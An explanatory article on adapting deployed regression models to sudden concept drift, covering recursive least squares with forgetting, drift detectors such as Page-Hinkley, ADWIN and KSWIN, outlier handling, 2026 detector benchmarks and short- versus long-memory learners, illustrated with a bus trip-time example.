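# Adapting deployed regression models to sudden distribution shifts: memory, reservoir sampling and retraining triggers

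## What does a sudden change do to a deployed regression model?

A regression model predicts a number, such as a price, a temperature or a travel time, from a set of measured inputs. Engineers usually train the model on past records and then use it on new data. This works only while the process behind the data stays roughly as it was during training. When that process changes, the model keeps running but produces plausible but wrong numbers. Researchers call such a change *concept drift*, and study how to detect it and repair a model while it stays in use.

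The data form a *data stream*, a sequence of pairs $(x_1, y_1), (x_2, y_2), \dots$ that arrive one at a time or in small batches and are too many to store. Suppose a transit agency predicts how long a bus trip will take. The input $x_t$ holds the hour of day and the rainfall, and the output $y_t$ is the trip time in minutes, which the agency learns when the bus reaches its last stop.

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) describes a loop in which a deployed model first predicts $\hat{y}_t$ from $x_t$. Once the true value $y_t$ arrives, sometimes after a delay, the system computes the loss, a measure of how far off the prediction was. It may then use the pair $(x_t, y_t)$ to update the model before the next prediction. *Test-then-train* evaluation scores the model inside this loop, using each pair for testing before training so that the model is never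 scored on a pair it has already trained on.

### Kinds of drift

A *concept* is the relation between inputs and output that holds during some stretch of the stream. Formally, the data in that stretch follow a joint distribution $P(x, y)$, and concept drift occurs between times $t$ and $t+\delta$ if

$$P_t(x, y) \neq P_{t+\delta}(x, y).$$

The joint distribution $P(x, y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x)$ can change through either factor. *Real drift* is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, the distribution of outputs for a given input. If a bridge closes and the bus has to take a detour, a dry trip at nine in the morning takes longer than it used to. *Virtual drift* is a change in only $P(x)$, the distribution of inputs. In an unusually wet month, the bus makes more rainy trips, but rainy trips take as long as before.

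Virtual drift harms a model only if the model is imperfect. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. The new inputs may be concentrated in a region where the training data were sparse and the model is only roughly right, or they may fall in a region that the training data never covered. The paper discusses classification, where the output is a category, but the argument also applies to regression. For example, a model fitted to only three rainy trips is likely to make poor predictions for other trips in the rain.

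*Learning from Data Streams (2022)* adds to the definition that the change must be unforeseeable. Summers are hotter than winters every year, so this pattern is part of the concept. The condition makes practical sense because an engineer can prepare the model for winter by including the date as an input, but the date doesn't help the model handle an unannounced bridge closure.

Drift also differs in speed. If $a$ marks a data point from the old concept and $b$ one from the new, *sudden drift* looks like $aaaabbbb$, as when the bridge closes overnight. *Gradual drift* looks like $aaababbb$, with the two concepts alternating for a while, as when drivers switch to a new route one by one. In *recurring drift*, an old concept returns, giving $aaabbbaaa$, for instance when the bridge reopens. Many authors also list *incremental drift*, in which the relation itself passes through intermediate states,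 as when traffic gets a little heavier each week. Others count this as gradual drift.

An outlier is different from all of these changes. If one bus arrives very late because of a flat tyre, the model should stay as it is. But the first trip after a bridge closure looks much the same.

### The hidden variable

When identical inputs suddenly give a different output, it is usually because the output also depends on something the model doesn't receive as input. Widmer and Kubat, in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, call this the hidden context. For example, mild weather means one thing in Siberia and another in Central Africa. They also describe a program that learned to move work away from overloaded computers in a cluster. Its only inputs were the lengths of the processor and disk queues, but the queue length that amounted to overload varied with the kind of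 work the machines were doing. In *Power Plant Performance Modeling with Concept Drift* (Xu, Xu and Yan, 2017), the hidden variable is the efficiency of a gas turbine's compressor, which jumps when operators wash the compressor.

Write the output as $y = f(x, h)$ plus noise, where $h$ is the hidden variable. While $h = h_0$, the best prediction is $f(x, h_0)$; after the change it is $f(x, h_1)$. A single fixed model that sees only $x$ has to give one answer for both. If the new condition holds for a fraction $p$ of the time, independently of $x$, the answer with the smallest average squared error is the weighted mean $(1-p)\,f(x,h_0) + p\,f(x,h_1)$, and this leaves an error of

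$$p(1-p)\,\bigl(f(x,h_1) - f(x,h_0)\bigr)^2$$

on top of the noise. Say the trip takes 30 minutes with the bridge open and 36 with it closed, and each condition holds half the time. The compromise is 33 minutes, which is 3 minutes off on every single trip. A larger training set does not reduce this error, and neither does a more flexible model. What would help is to measure $h$, or to add an input that carries information about it (the duration of the last few trips, for instance). Failing that, the model itself has to change when $h$ does.

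Real drift in this statistical sense can occur even when the process that produces the output stays the same. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover, and severity is missing from the data. If the mix of severities shifts, the observed relation between treatment and recovery can shift with it, even though the treatment works just as well as before for patients of any given severity. A model that predicts recovery from treatment then needs updating, but the updated model is not evidence that the treatment has become less effective.

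### Measuring the damage

Two error measures recur in this field. The *mean squared error* (MSE) over $n$ predictions is

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2,$$

in which a miss of 6 minutes counts as much as 36 misses of 1 minute. Its square root, the RMSE, is in the units of the output. The *mean absolute percentage error* (MAPE) is

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{y_i - \hat{y}_i}{y_i}\right|.$$

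MAPE makes errors easy to compare across outputs of different sizes, but it is undefined when a true value is zero and unstable when one is close to zero.

The choice of formula often matters less than the choice of which predictions to average. Imagine 2,000 bus trips with a typical error of 4%, except for the 50 trips after the bridge closes, when the error is 17%. The average over all 2,000 is 4.3%. A manager reading that figure would conclude that nothing much had happened, while passengers had spent 50 trips missing their connections. Sun, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation for Regressive Analyses on Evolving Data Streams*, make the same point about regression streams: an overall score does not show how a model recovers from drift. They therefore set out two scores, a cumulative one over everything since the start and one over a sliding window of the most recent $n$ points.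 (They call the windowed score "prequential", a word that other authors use for test-then-train evaluation in general.)

The gap can be large in practice. Xu and colleagues tested their own adaptive method on 265 simulated power-plant series with sudden changes, each 2,000 points long. Its MAPE was 0.81% over all the data after the initial training set, within the 1% that plant operators expect. But its MAPE was 2.12% over the stretch that began 100 points before the change and ran through it, which is a much better test of how the method handles sudden drift.

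### Updating a model point by point

The obvious remedy is to adjust the model a little after each new data point, an *incremental update*. For a linear model the classic way to do so is *recursive least squares*. Let $\phi_k$ be the row of inputs at step $k$ and $\theta_k$ the column of coefficients, so that the prediction is $\phi_k\theta_k$. In the form given by Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, here for a single output, the update is

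$$P_{k+1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(P_k - \frac{P_k\phi_k^{T}\phi_k P_k}{\lambda + \phi_k P_k \phi_k^{T}}\right),$$

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + P_{k+1}\phi_k^{T}\,(y_k - \phi_k\theta_k).$$

The bracket in the second line is the latest prediction error. The matrix $P$ turns that error into a correction for each coefficient, and $P$ shrinks as evidence accumulates. The *forgetting factor* $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, gives an error from $j$ steps ago the weight $\lambda^j$. With $\lambda = 1$, every point counts equally, and the result matches an ordinary least-squares fit to the whole history, apart from the influence of the starting guess. *OLR-WAA* (Abu-Shaira and Shi, 2025) notes that the method needs no learning rate and converges fast, but the computation per step grows with the square of the number of coefficients.

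If the bus model has only one coefficient, the typical trip time, with $\phi_k = 1$ throughout and $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is the mean of all trips so far. After 1,000 trips of 30 minutes, the bridge closes and trips take 36 minutes. The first slow trip moves the estimate by 6/1001 of a minute, about a third of a second. After 1,000 slow trips, the estimate has reached 33 minutes, halfway to the new trip time. Goel and colleagues prove more generally that without forgetting, and with inputs that keep varying enough, $P$ shrinks to zero, so each new error has less and less effect.

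With $\lambda = 0.99$, the same estimate covers half the gap in 69 trips. With $\lambda = 0.9$ it takes 7, but the estimate is about as noisy as an average of 19 trips, and it stays that noisy even in months when no bridge closes. Goel and colleagues report that performance is often extremely sensitive to $\lambda$ and that practitioners usually settle on a value between 0.99 and 0.9999 by trial and error. At 0.9999, covering half the gap would take nearly 7,000 trips. *Stability of Certainty-Equivalent Adaptive LQR for Linear Systems with Unknown Time-Varying Parameters (2025)* raises the same difficulty in control engineering, where the designer has to match the forgetting factor to a speed of change that may not be known.

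Forgetting also causes a less obvious problem when inputs stop varying. Goel and colleagues simulate a system where this happens after 2,500 steps. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the stored information about one combination of coefficients decays towards zero, and the corresponding part of $P$ grows without limit. In the bus model, a long dry spell would do this to the rainfall coefficient. Nothing looks wrong until the first shower, when one unusual trip can make that coefficient very inaccurate.

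Few real processes are linear, and the *extreme learning machine* (ELM) gets around this cheaply. It is a neural network with one hidden layer of $L$ units:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{L}\beta_i\,h_i(x).$$

The weights inside each hidden unit $h_i$ are set at random and stay fixed. Training fits only the output weights $\beta_i$, and because the prediction is linear in them, least squares finds them in one step. The *online sequential* version, OS-ELM, combines this network with recursive least squares (Liang, 2008, *Sequential learning for extreme learning machine*). It computes initial output weights from a first batch of at least $L$ points, then applies the update above with the vector of hidden-unit outputs in place of $\phi_k$. It can discard each data point after use.

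The standard OS-ELM update has no forgetting factor (in effect, $\lambda = 1$), so it should adapt slowly, like the running mean. Simulations by Xu and colleagues suggest that it does. On the series with sudden changes, OS-ELM, updated at every point, had a MAPE of 5.15% around the change, compared with 5.20% for an ELM that was never updated. This difference is far smaller than the spread between series. Updating helped much more on 235 series with gradual changes, where the MAPE was 4.53% for OS-ELM and 8.90% for the ELM that was never updated. The experiment did not isolate the missing forgetting factor as the cause, but Gama and colleagues describe the same weakness in online learners generally. Without an explicit way to forget, such a learner adapts only as new data dilute the old, which is tolerable for slow drift but too slow for an abrupt change.

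### Four decisions after a change

To recover faster, a system has to detect the change, keep the right data, choose which of the data to train on, and decide when the new model should take over. These decisions depend on one another. Suppose the agency stores the last 100 trips and an alarm goes off 30 trips after the bridge closes. The store now holds 70 trips over the bridge and 30 around it. A model of the typical trip time trained on all 100 predicts 31.8 minutes, which is more than 4 minutes too short. Training on only the 30 recent trips corrects the typical trip time, but they are too few to show much about how rain or rush hour affects the journey, and the old trips may hold useful information about both. It is also unclear whether a model trained on 30 trips should replace the old one immediately. An earlier alarm would have left even fewer new trips to train on.

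*Active* methods adapt only when a *drift detector*, a statistical test on the errors or the data, signals a change. This saves computation and avoids adapting to noise, but if the detector misses a change, the model stays wrong. *Passive* methods adapt continuously, on the assumption that change may come at any time and at any speed. Recursive least squares with a constant forgetting factor is a passive method. It does not depend on detecting changes, but the forgetting factor fixes its speed of recovery in advance.

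Some methods combine continuous updating with a triggered response to change. *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares (2023)* describes covariance resetting, in which the algorithm runs as usual until it meets some criterion, then sets $P$ to a chosen, typically larger, matrix. The reset leaves the coefficients unchanged but makes them respond strongly to the next few errors. *A Numerical Investigation of Indirect Adaptive Predictive Control with Structure-Informed Nonlinear Regressors (2026)* includes a milder variant, in which large recent errors trigger faster forgetting. In *Learning in nonstationary environments*, Alippi, Qi and Roveri (2017) propose a hybrid on a larger scale, which adapts continuously in everyday use and retrains when a detector signals a change. The labels "passive" and "active" are loose. Xu and colleagues class their method as passive because it updates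 its models at every point, but it also trains an additional model whenever the latest percentage error exceeds a set threshold.

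## How can a learner tell a sudden change from noise?

A drift detector can raise a *false alarm* when nothing has changed but a few errors happen to be large. It can also respond late to a real change, which leaves the model wrong in the meantime. The number of points between the change and the alarm is the *detection delay*. Making a detector more sensitive usually shortens the delay but produces more false alarms.

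The simplest detector is a fixed error threshold, such as the one Xu and colleagues use to decide when to train an additional model. Suppose the bus model's errors normally follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, and the bridge closure makes every trip 6 minutes longer than predicted. If errors on successive trips are independent, three possible rules perform as follows:

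| Alarm rule | Average trips between false alarms | Average trips to detect the closure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One error above 9 minutes | 370 | 6.3 |
| One error above 6 minutes | 22 | 2 |
| Two errors in a row above 6 minutes | 505 | 6 |

Lowering the threshold from 9 minutes to 6 detects a change about four trips sooner but raises a false alarm every 22 trips. Requiring two large errors in a row detects the change sooner than the 9-minute rule and raises fewer false alarms. A single error is weak evidence of a change, so it helps to combine several, and detectors differ mainly in how they combine them.

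### The Page-Hinkley test

The *Page-Hinkley test* adds up how far the errors lie above their own average. Ikonomovska (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Regression Trees and Ensembles on Evolving Data Streams*, applies it to regression by monitoring the absolute error $e_t = |y_t - \hat{y}_t|$. Let $\bar{e}_t$ be the mean absolute error up to point $t$, and let $c$ be a small tolerance. The test keeps the sum

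$$m_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - \bar{e}_t - c)$$

and its lowest value so far, $M_T = \min_{t \le T} m_t$. It raises an alarm when $m_T - M_T$ exceeds an alarm level $A$. While nothing changes, the deviations from the mean roughly cancel and the tolerance pulls the sum down by $c$ per point. The minimum follows it down, so the difference stays small. When the errors rise, the sum climbs away from its minimum.

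Suppose the mean error rises from 1 minute to 5, the tolerance is 0.5 and the alarm level is 20. With no noise and the baseline held at 1, each point after the change adds $5 - 1 - 0.5 = 3.5$ to the difference. The difference is 17.5 after five points and 21 after six, so the alarm comes at the sixth point.

In the actual test, the baseline moves because the new errors enter the mean. With 100 points before the change, the alarm still comes at the sixth point after it, but barely (the difference is 20.2). With 10 earlier points, it comes at the ninth. With 3, it never comes, because the mean catches up before the sum reaches 20. After an alarm, the detector usually restarts with no earlier points, so it is slow to detect a second change.

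The delay is roughly $A/(\Delta - c)$, where $\Delta$ is the rise in the mean error, so doubling the alarm level to 40 moves the alarm from the sixth point to the twelfth. False alarms are much more sensitive to the alarm level. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) notes that the expected time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the alarm level for CUSUM, the family of cumulative tests that includes Page-Hinkley. A little extra delay can therefore prevent many false alarms, but the test will detect a real change only if the errors stay high long enough for the sum to reach the higher level.

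Ikonomovska found that a tolerance of 0.005 and an alarm level of 50 gave consistently good results on real and artificial regression data. But both settings are in the units of the error, so the right values depend on its scale. If the transit agency recorded trips in seconds instead of minutes, every deviation would be 60 times as large and the same settings would produce far more alarms. Ikonomovska also reports that a tolerance of 10% of the monitored signal's standard deviation worked best, and proposes a version that recomputes the tolerance from that standard deviation every 50 examples.

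The quality of the predictions also affects how well the tests work. Ikonomovska's model is a regression tree, which divides the inputs into ever smaller regions and runs a separate test at every branching point. A change that affects only trips over the bridge can then show up in its own region instead of being averaged out across the whole city. The tests worked better when they used errors from the final, most detailed level of the tree. When they used the cruder predictions from higher levels, most false alarms came from the top of the tree, where each prediction covers very different trips.

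### ADWIN and the problem of unbounded errors

In *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) presented *ADWIN* (adaptive windowing), which keeps a window of recent values and adjusts the window's length automatically. It does not need an alarm level in the units of the error. *Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing* describes the procedure. ADWIN adds the new value to the window, then compares the older and newer parts at every split that leaves both large enough. If the two parts differ by more than a bound at any split, it reports a change and drops the oldest data. It repeats the check until no split exceeds the bound. To save memory, it groups older values into buckets of increasing size and stores only their sums and variances.

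For values between 0 and 1, with $n_0$ values in the older part, $n_1$ in the newer part and $n = n_0 + n_1$, the bound on the difference between the two means is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{cut}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}.$$

Bifet and Gavaldà prove that if the mean has not changed, ADWIN shortens the window at any one step with probability at most $\delta$, which the user chooses. They also prove that if the true means of the two parts of the window differ by more than $2\varepsilon_{\text{cut}}$, ADWIN shortens the window with probability at least $1-\delta$.

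With $\delta = 0.01$ and a window of 200 values, ADWIN detects a change in the newest ten values only if their average differs from that of the other 190 by at least 0.77, most of the possible range. If it compares the newest 100 values with the oldest 100, a difference of 0.34 is enough. ADWIN therefore detects large changes quickly and small ones only after much more data has come in, and nobody has to specify in advance which to expect.

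The proof requires values within a known range. A classifier's errors meet this condition, because each is either 0 or 1, but a regression error has no upper limit. If the errors lie between 0 and $R$, the bound grows by a factor of $R$. Suppose the agency assumes that no prediction will be more than 60 minutes off. With 100 trips on each side of the closure, the mean errors must then differ by 20 minutes for ADWIN to detect a change. To detect a rise of 6 minutes, it would need about 1,400 trips on each side. Capping every error at 15 minutes cuts this to about 70, as long as the cap doesn't hide much of the rise. Bifet and Gavaldà also give a version whose main term uses the observed variance, which helps when most errors are far smaller than the largest possible one.

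Software does not necessarily enforce the range. The Python library scikit-multiflow accepts any numeric value as input to ADWIN, according to its documentation page *skmultiflow.drift detection.ADWIN*, although the library's own learners supply only 0 for a wrong prediction and 1 for a correct one. An engineer who feeds in raw errors measured in minutes will still get alarms, but the guarantee on false alarms no longer holds.

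### KSWIN

Page-Hinkley and ADWIN both look for a change in the mean. *KSWIN* (Kolmogorov-Smirnov windowing) compares whole distributions. It keeps a window of fixed size, takes the latest $r$ values as one sample, and draws another $r$ values at random from the older part of the window. For each sample, let $F(x)$ be the share of values at or below $x$. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two curves, and KSWIN raises an alarm when

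$$\max_x |F_{\text{new}}(x) - F_{\text{old}}(x)| > \sqrt{\frac{-\ln\alpha}{r}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the sensitivity. With $r = 30$ and $\alpha = 0.005$ the limit is 0.42.

If the bus model's error changes from 3 minutes on every trip to 1 minute on half the trips and 5 on the rest, the mean error is still 3, so a test on the mean does not detect the change. KSWIN does raise an alarm, because the distance between the two error distributions is 0.5, though whether the alarm is useful depends on the application. KSWIN needs no upper limit on the errors, but it runs a new test at every point, so false alarms accumulate over a long stream even if the rate per test is small.

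### Detectors built for right-or-wrong errors

Two of the best-known detectors come from classification. The *Drift Detection Method* (DDM) tracks the share $p$ of wrong predictions and its standard deviation $s = \sqrt{p(1-p)/t}$ after $t$ predictions. It records $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$, the values of $p$ and $s$ when $p + s$ was lowest, and raises an alarm when $p + s$ exceeds $p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$. The *Early Drift Detection Method* (EDDM) tracks the number of predictions between consecutive mistakes and raises an alarm when mistakes come much closer together.

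Using either method on regression requires a cutoff for how large an error counts as wrong. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression*, object that this discards the size of the error, which is the most useful signal in regression, and makes the result depend on an arbitrary cutoff. With a cutoff of 5 minutes, a rise in the typical error from 1 minute to 4 goes unnoticed, and so does a rise from 6 to 30. DDM also calculates the variance of the errors from their mean, which works for right-or-wrong errors but not for regression errors. Two bus routes can have the same mean error and very different spreads, so a detector has to estimate the spread separately.

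### Outliers

Keeping the size of the error has a drawback too, because a single huge error can trigger a cumulative test. In the Page-Hinkley example, one bus that arrives 25 minutes late because of a flat tyre adds 23.5 to the sum and sets off the alarm at once. Outliers that enter the training data can also make a real change harder to see, because they distort the model and inflate its normal errors.

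The method of Wang and colleagues tries to tell a sudden change from noise by waiting for one more point. It fits a linear model to a window of data, using a regression method that limits the influence of outliers, and records the mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of the errors in that window. A new point is suspicious if its error exceeds $\hat\mu + 2\hat\sigma$. If the next error is back below that level, the method treats the suspicious point as an isolated disturbance and doesn't pass it to the drift detector. It also labels the point an outlier if its error exceeded $\hat\mu + 2.6\hat\sigma$. If the next error is also above $\hat\mu + 2\hat\sigma$, the method passes the suspicious point to the detector. Two unrelated disturbances in a row would therefore send the first one to the detector.

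The detector itself resembles Page-Hinkley with a fading memory. It updates

$$S_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)S_t + \gamma(R_t - \bar{R}_t),$$

where $R_t$ is the latest absolute error to reach it, $\bar{R}_t$ is the mean of those since the last reset, and $\gamma$ sets how fast old evidence fades. An alarm follows when $S$ rises above its past minimum by more than a set fraction of the recent average error. Because that limit scales with the errors, switching from minutes to seconds changes nothing. After an alarm, the method checks whether $\bar{R}_t$ has been rising or falling, which helps it separate an abrupt change from the end of an incremental one.

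Wang and colleagues tested the method on artificial regression streams of 50,000 points, with a change every 1,000 points and outliers making up 1% or 2% of the data. They report that the rival detectors became less precise as the share of outliers grew, and that Page-Hinkley also became slower. But across six streams and five regression methods, the new detector had the lowest prediction error in only 14 of the 30 combinations and tied for lowest in 4. Its error also varied widely. With Huber regression on abrupt changes, its MAPE was 0.12% when 2% of the points were outliers, by far the lowest of the five detectors, but 2.73% when only 1% were, which was the highest. These scores leave out the points that each detector flagged as outliers or drift, so the detectors were not all scored on the same data, and those that flagged more of the difficult points had an easier test.

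### Matching the response to the size of the drop

*DAO-GP Drift Aware Online Non-Linear Regression Gaussian-Process* (Abu-Shaira, Rattani and Shi, 2025) presents another recent regression method, DAO-GP, which grades its alarms. The method starts from a *Gaussian process*, a model that keeps a probability distribution over possible curves instead of a single fitted one. Its *kernel* is a function that sets how strongly the output at one input affects the prediction at another, and so how smooth or wavy the curves are.

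For each small batch of data, the detector computes a performance score such as $R^2$, the share of the variation in the output that the predictions explain. It compares the latest score with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the previous 30. A score below $\mu - z\sigma$ counts as abrupt drift, where $z$ depends on the false-alarm probability the user will accept. Most of the experiments use a probability of 0.6%, which makes $z$ about 2.5. After an abrupt drift, the system re-fits the kernel's parameters and checks again. If performance is still poor, it tries other kernels. A smaller drop counts as minor drift and leads only to re-fitting. Drops of less than 0.005 below the mean count as normal.

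Suppose the mean score is 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.02. A score below 0.90 then counts as abrupt drift, and a score between 0.90 and 0.945 counts as minor drift. If the scores follow a bell curve, as the method assumes, about 40% of batches will fall below 0.945 when nothing has changed. The 0.6% false-alarm rate therefore applies only to the response to abrupt drift, and the response to minor drift could run often on a noisy stream.

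In tests on artificial data with one abrupt change, DAO-GP reached an $R^2$ of 0.9994 with 3 inputs and 0.918 with 50. Its scores for incremental and gradual drift were between 0.92 and 0.98. Two other online regression methods performed much worse once drift began, while DAO-GP mostly kept its accuracy. Abu-Shaira and colleagues do not report detection delays or false-alarm rates, so it is hard to tell how much of this success comes from the detector. The model also always gives less weight to old data, which would help it recover even if the detector raised no alarm.

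### When the model recovers before the alarm

In the cases so far, the model's errors stayed high until the detector responded, but a model that updates continuously may recover before then. In the Page-Hinkley example, if after four points the error is back to 1 minute, the sum reaches 14 and then falls by 0.5 per point, so the detector never raises an alarm.

Minato and colleagues studied this effect in classifiers. Their main model was an Adaptive Random Forest, a collection of decision trees that update with every point. Each tree has its own ADWIN, and the forest replaces the tree when that ADWIN reports a change. A separate CUSUM detector monitored the errors of the whole forest. In simulations where a sudden change raised the error rate by 2 to 50 percentage points, this detector, with an alarm level of 50, caught fewer than 1% of the changes, whatever their size.

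With the alarm level at 25, the detector missed every change below 11 points. It missed only 8% of changes near 33 points, but 96% at 50 points. A cumulative detector's evidence is roughly the size of the jump multiplied by how long the errors stay high, and the forest adapted so much faster to larger jumps that this total fell. With the alarm level at 8, the detector caught nearly every change above 15 points, but it raised far too many false alarms once the stream had some background noise.

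To find out what was removing the evidence, Minato and colleagues replayed the same streams with parts of the forest switched off. Ordinary updates inside the existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in error, and the first replacement of a tree for only 0.7%. But replacements still affected detection. For a jump of 33 points and an alarm level of 50, the detector caught 49 of 100 changes when all replacements were blocked, 18 when the forest could replace one tree, and none when it could replace trees freely. In many runs the sum was evidently so close to the alarm level that losing a little evidence was enough to prevent detection.

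ADWIN largely avoids the problem because it compares two parts of a window instead of waiting for a sum to build up. On simulated financial data, Page-Hinkley detected none of 1,080 changes when it monitored the forest, but 932 when it monitored a single tree with no drift response. ADWIN still detected nearly all of them with the forest. But ADWIN can miss changes if it checks for them too rarely. In the earlier simulations with jumps of up to 50 points, an external ADWIN that checked only every 32 points, a common software default, missed more than half of the changes above 35 points when the forest's internal detectors checked at every point. When both checked at every point, it missed fewer than 5% of the changes above 30 points. KSWIN detected every change in the financial data, but gave eight or nine false alarms per 1,000 points on streams where the classifier already made some mistakes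 before the change. One reason is that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test assumes continuous values, and right-or-wrong errors are not continuous. Regression errors are, so this weakness should matter less for them.

The same masking can happen in regression, for example with recursive least squares. After the bridge closes, the bus model's error starts at 6 minutes and is multiplied by the forgetting factor on each trip. Suppose there is no noise and a Page-Hinkley test has a fixed baseline, a tolerance of 0.5 and an alarm level of 50. With a forgetting factor of 0.99, the alarm goes off on the tenth trip. With 0.9, the test's sum peaks at about 43, so the alarm never goes off. A larger change is still easier to detect than a small one here, because the model closes the same fraction of the gap on each trip, whatever its size. The paradoxical result requires a model that adapts faster when its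 errors are large.

A missed alarm does little harm if the model has already recovered and nothing else depends on the alarm. It becomes a problem when the system also uses alarms to decide which stored points are stale. When Minato and colleagues stopped the forest from replacing its trees or otherwise responding to drift, Page-Hinkley detected 913 of the 1,080 changes. However, in a separate simulation of the largest jump, the accuracy of the non-adaptive forest afterwards was about 75%, compared with 98% for the adaptive forest. They also suggest delaying the model's updates until an alarm arrives, but have not tested this.

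### What the 2026 benchmarks change

If a detector's performance depends this much on the model it monitors, detectors may rank differently with different models. Two 2026 benchmarks, both using classifiers, support this.

In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) compared 14 detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, then introduced a change at a random point, so they knew exactly when it happened. They repeated this 50 times for each dataset and kind of change. They tuned each detector on the other six datasets to avoid fitting its settings to the data used for scoring. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct (*precision*) with the share of changes detected (*recall*) and runs from 0 to 1.

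The most consistent detectors were SEED and STEPD, which both compare recent errors with older ones, but even their scores were modest. When one class abruptly took the label of another, the average F1 was 0.37 for SEED, 0.33 for STEPD, 0.16 for ADWIN and 0.09 for Page-Hinkley. Another detector, GMA, found almost every change in the benchmark, but more than 90% of its alarms were false.

Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that Page-Hinkley has fundamental limitations, since tuning did not make it perform well. Their search settings cast some doubt on this. They allowed only alarm levels of 30 or more, with forgetting factors between 0.5 and 0.999. If the running sum is multiplied by that factor at every step, as in a widely used implementation, and each prediction is scored only as right or wrong, the sum can never exceed 10 when the factor is 0.9, or 2 when it is 0.5. Three of the six factors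 in the search could then never produce an alarm. In a smaller test with five classifiers, Page-Hinkley scored between 0 and 0.06 with four of them and 0.78 with the fifth, close to the best detector.

The other benchmark, *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026), starts from this dependence. It first compared three detectors on the same artificial stream, changing only the classifier whose errors they monitored. The score rewarded fast detection and rare false alarms. With a naive Bayes classifier, DDM came first with 29.6 and CUSUM second with 14.2. With a decision tree, CUSUM scored 40.4 and DDM came last with 1.1.

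Iovine and colleagues then replaced the usual classifiers with a simple one that predicts from counts of the most recent points and forgets older ones on a fixed schedule, so that they could control how the model itself adapted. They tested every detector at its default settings on 16 datasets, and none was best on every measure. ADWIN detected the most changes and was among the fastest, but was prone to false alarms. Page-Hinkley was slow but gave few false alarms, and its overall score was competitive. Cerqueira and colleagues reached a very different conclusion about Page-Hinkley. In both benchmarks, gradual changes were harder to detect than abrupt ones.

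Neither ranking carries over directly to regression, where errors vary in size and have no upper limit. The more useful lesson is to calibrate a detector together with the model it will monitor. Minato and colleagues describe how to calibrate a cumulative detector by simulating changes across the range of sizes that matter and recording how high the sum climbs each time. The alarm level must be low enough that 95% of the simulated changes would cross it, but high enough to keep false alarms rare. For their forest, a level of about 22 worked for jumps between 20 and 40 percentage points, but no level met both conditions for jumps below 12 points.

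The transit agency could do the same by replaying its recorded trips with 6 minutes added from a random date onwards, while the model updates as it would in service. If the sum climbs no higher in these replays than on the unaltered records, no alarm level will work, and the agency needs a different detector or a model that adapts more slowly.

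## Why keep a short-term and a long-term memory?

An alarm shows at best that something has changed. It doesn't determine how much past data to train on. If the model is trained on a single window of recent data, a short window lets it adapt fast but makes it noisy, because it is fitted to few points. A long window keeps the model accurate until the concept changes, but the model then stays wrong until the old points have left the window.

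Suppose the bus model predicts the mean of the last $n$ trips. Trip times vary around their true mean with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 3$ minutes, and the bridge closure adds $\Delta = 6$ minutes. In quiet periods, the random error of the mean adds $\sigma^2/n$ to the squared error of every prediction. After the closure, the window takes $n$ trips to fill with new data, and the extra squared error over those trips adds up to about $\Delta^2 n/3$. If a change of this size comes once every $T$ trips, the average cost per trip is

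$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\Delta^2 n}{3T},$$

which is lowest at $n = (\sigma/\Delta)\sqrt{3T}$. With one change per 1,000 trips, the best window holds 27 trips. With one per 10,000, it holds 87. The agency doesn't know how often bridges will close, so it cannot work out $n$ in advance. Even the right window is a compromise: 27 trips leave a typical error of 0.6 minutes in quiet periods and still take 27 trips to forget the open bridge. A model that also has to learn the effects of rain and rush hour needs a longer window.

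*KNN Classifier with Self Adjusting Memory for Heterogeneous Concept Drift*, by Losing, Hammer and Wersing, shows the same conflict in classification. It uses *k nearest neighbours* (kNN), which predicts from the $k$ stored points whose inputs are most similar to the new one. On a stream where clusters of points abruptly swap places every 3,000 points, the error rate was 45.9% with a window of 5,000 points and 10.2% with a window of 1,000. On a stream where earlier conditions keep coming back, the error rate was 7.4% with the longer window and 13.7% with the shorter one.

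### Two models instead of one window

*Paired learners for concept drift* (Bach and Maloof, 2008) pairs a stable learner, which learns from all its experience, with a reactive learner, which learns only from a short recent window. The stable learner makes the predictions, but the method replaces it when the reactive learner becomes sufficiently more accurate over the recent window. On two artificial and three real classification problems, the pair matched or beat methods that needed more time and memory.

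The second model helps distinguish change from noise. If the bus model's errors rise, the roads may have changed, or traffic may have become more erratic. A detector that monitors one model registers larger errors in both cases. A model trained on recent trips does better than the old one only if the roads have changed, so switching to it is useful only in that case.

*Concept Drift Learning with Alternating Learners* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2017) adapts the idea to regression. It comes from largely the same General Electric team as the power-plant ensemble described earlier, but the method is simpler. The long-memory model is an OS-ELM, the network with random hidden units and output weights updated by recursive least squares. The short-memory model is an ELM refitted after every batch to the last $W$ batches.

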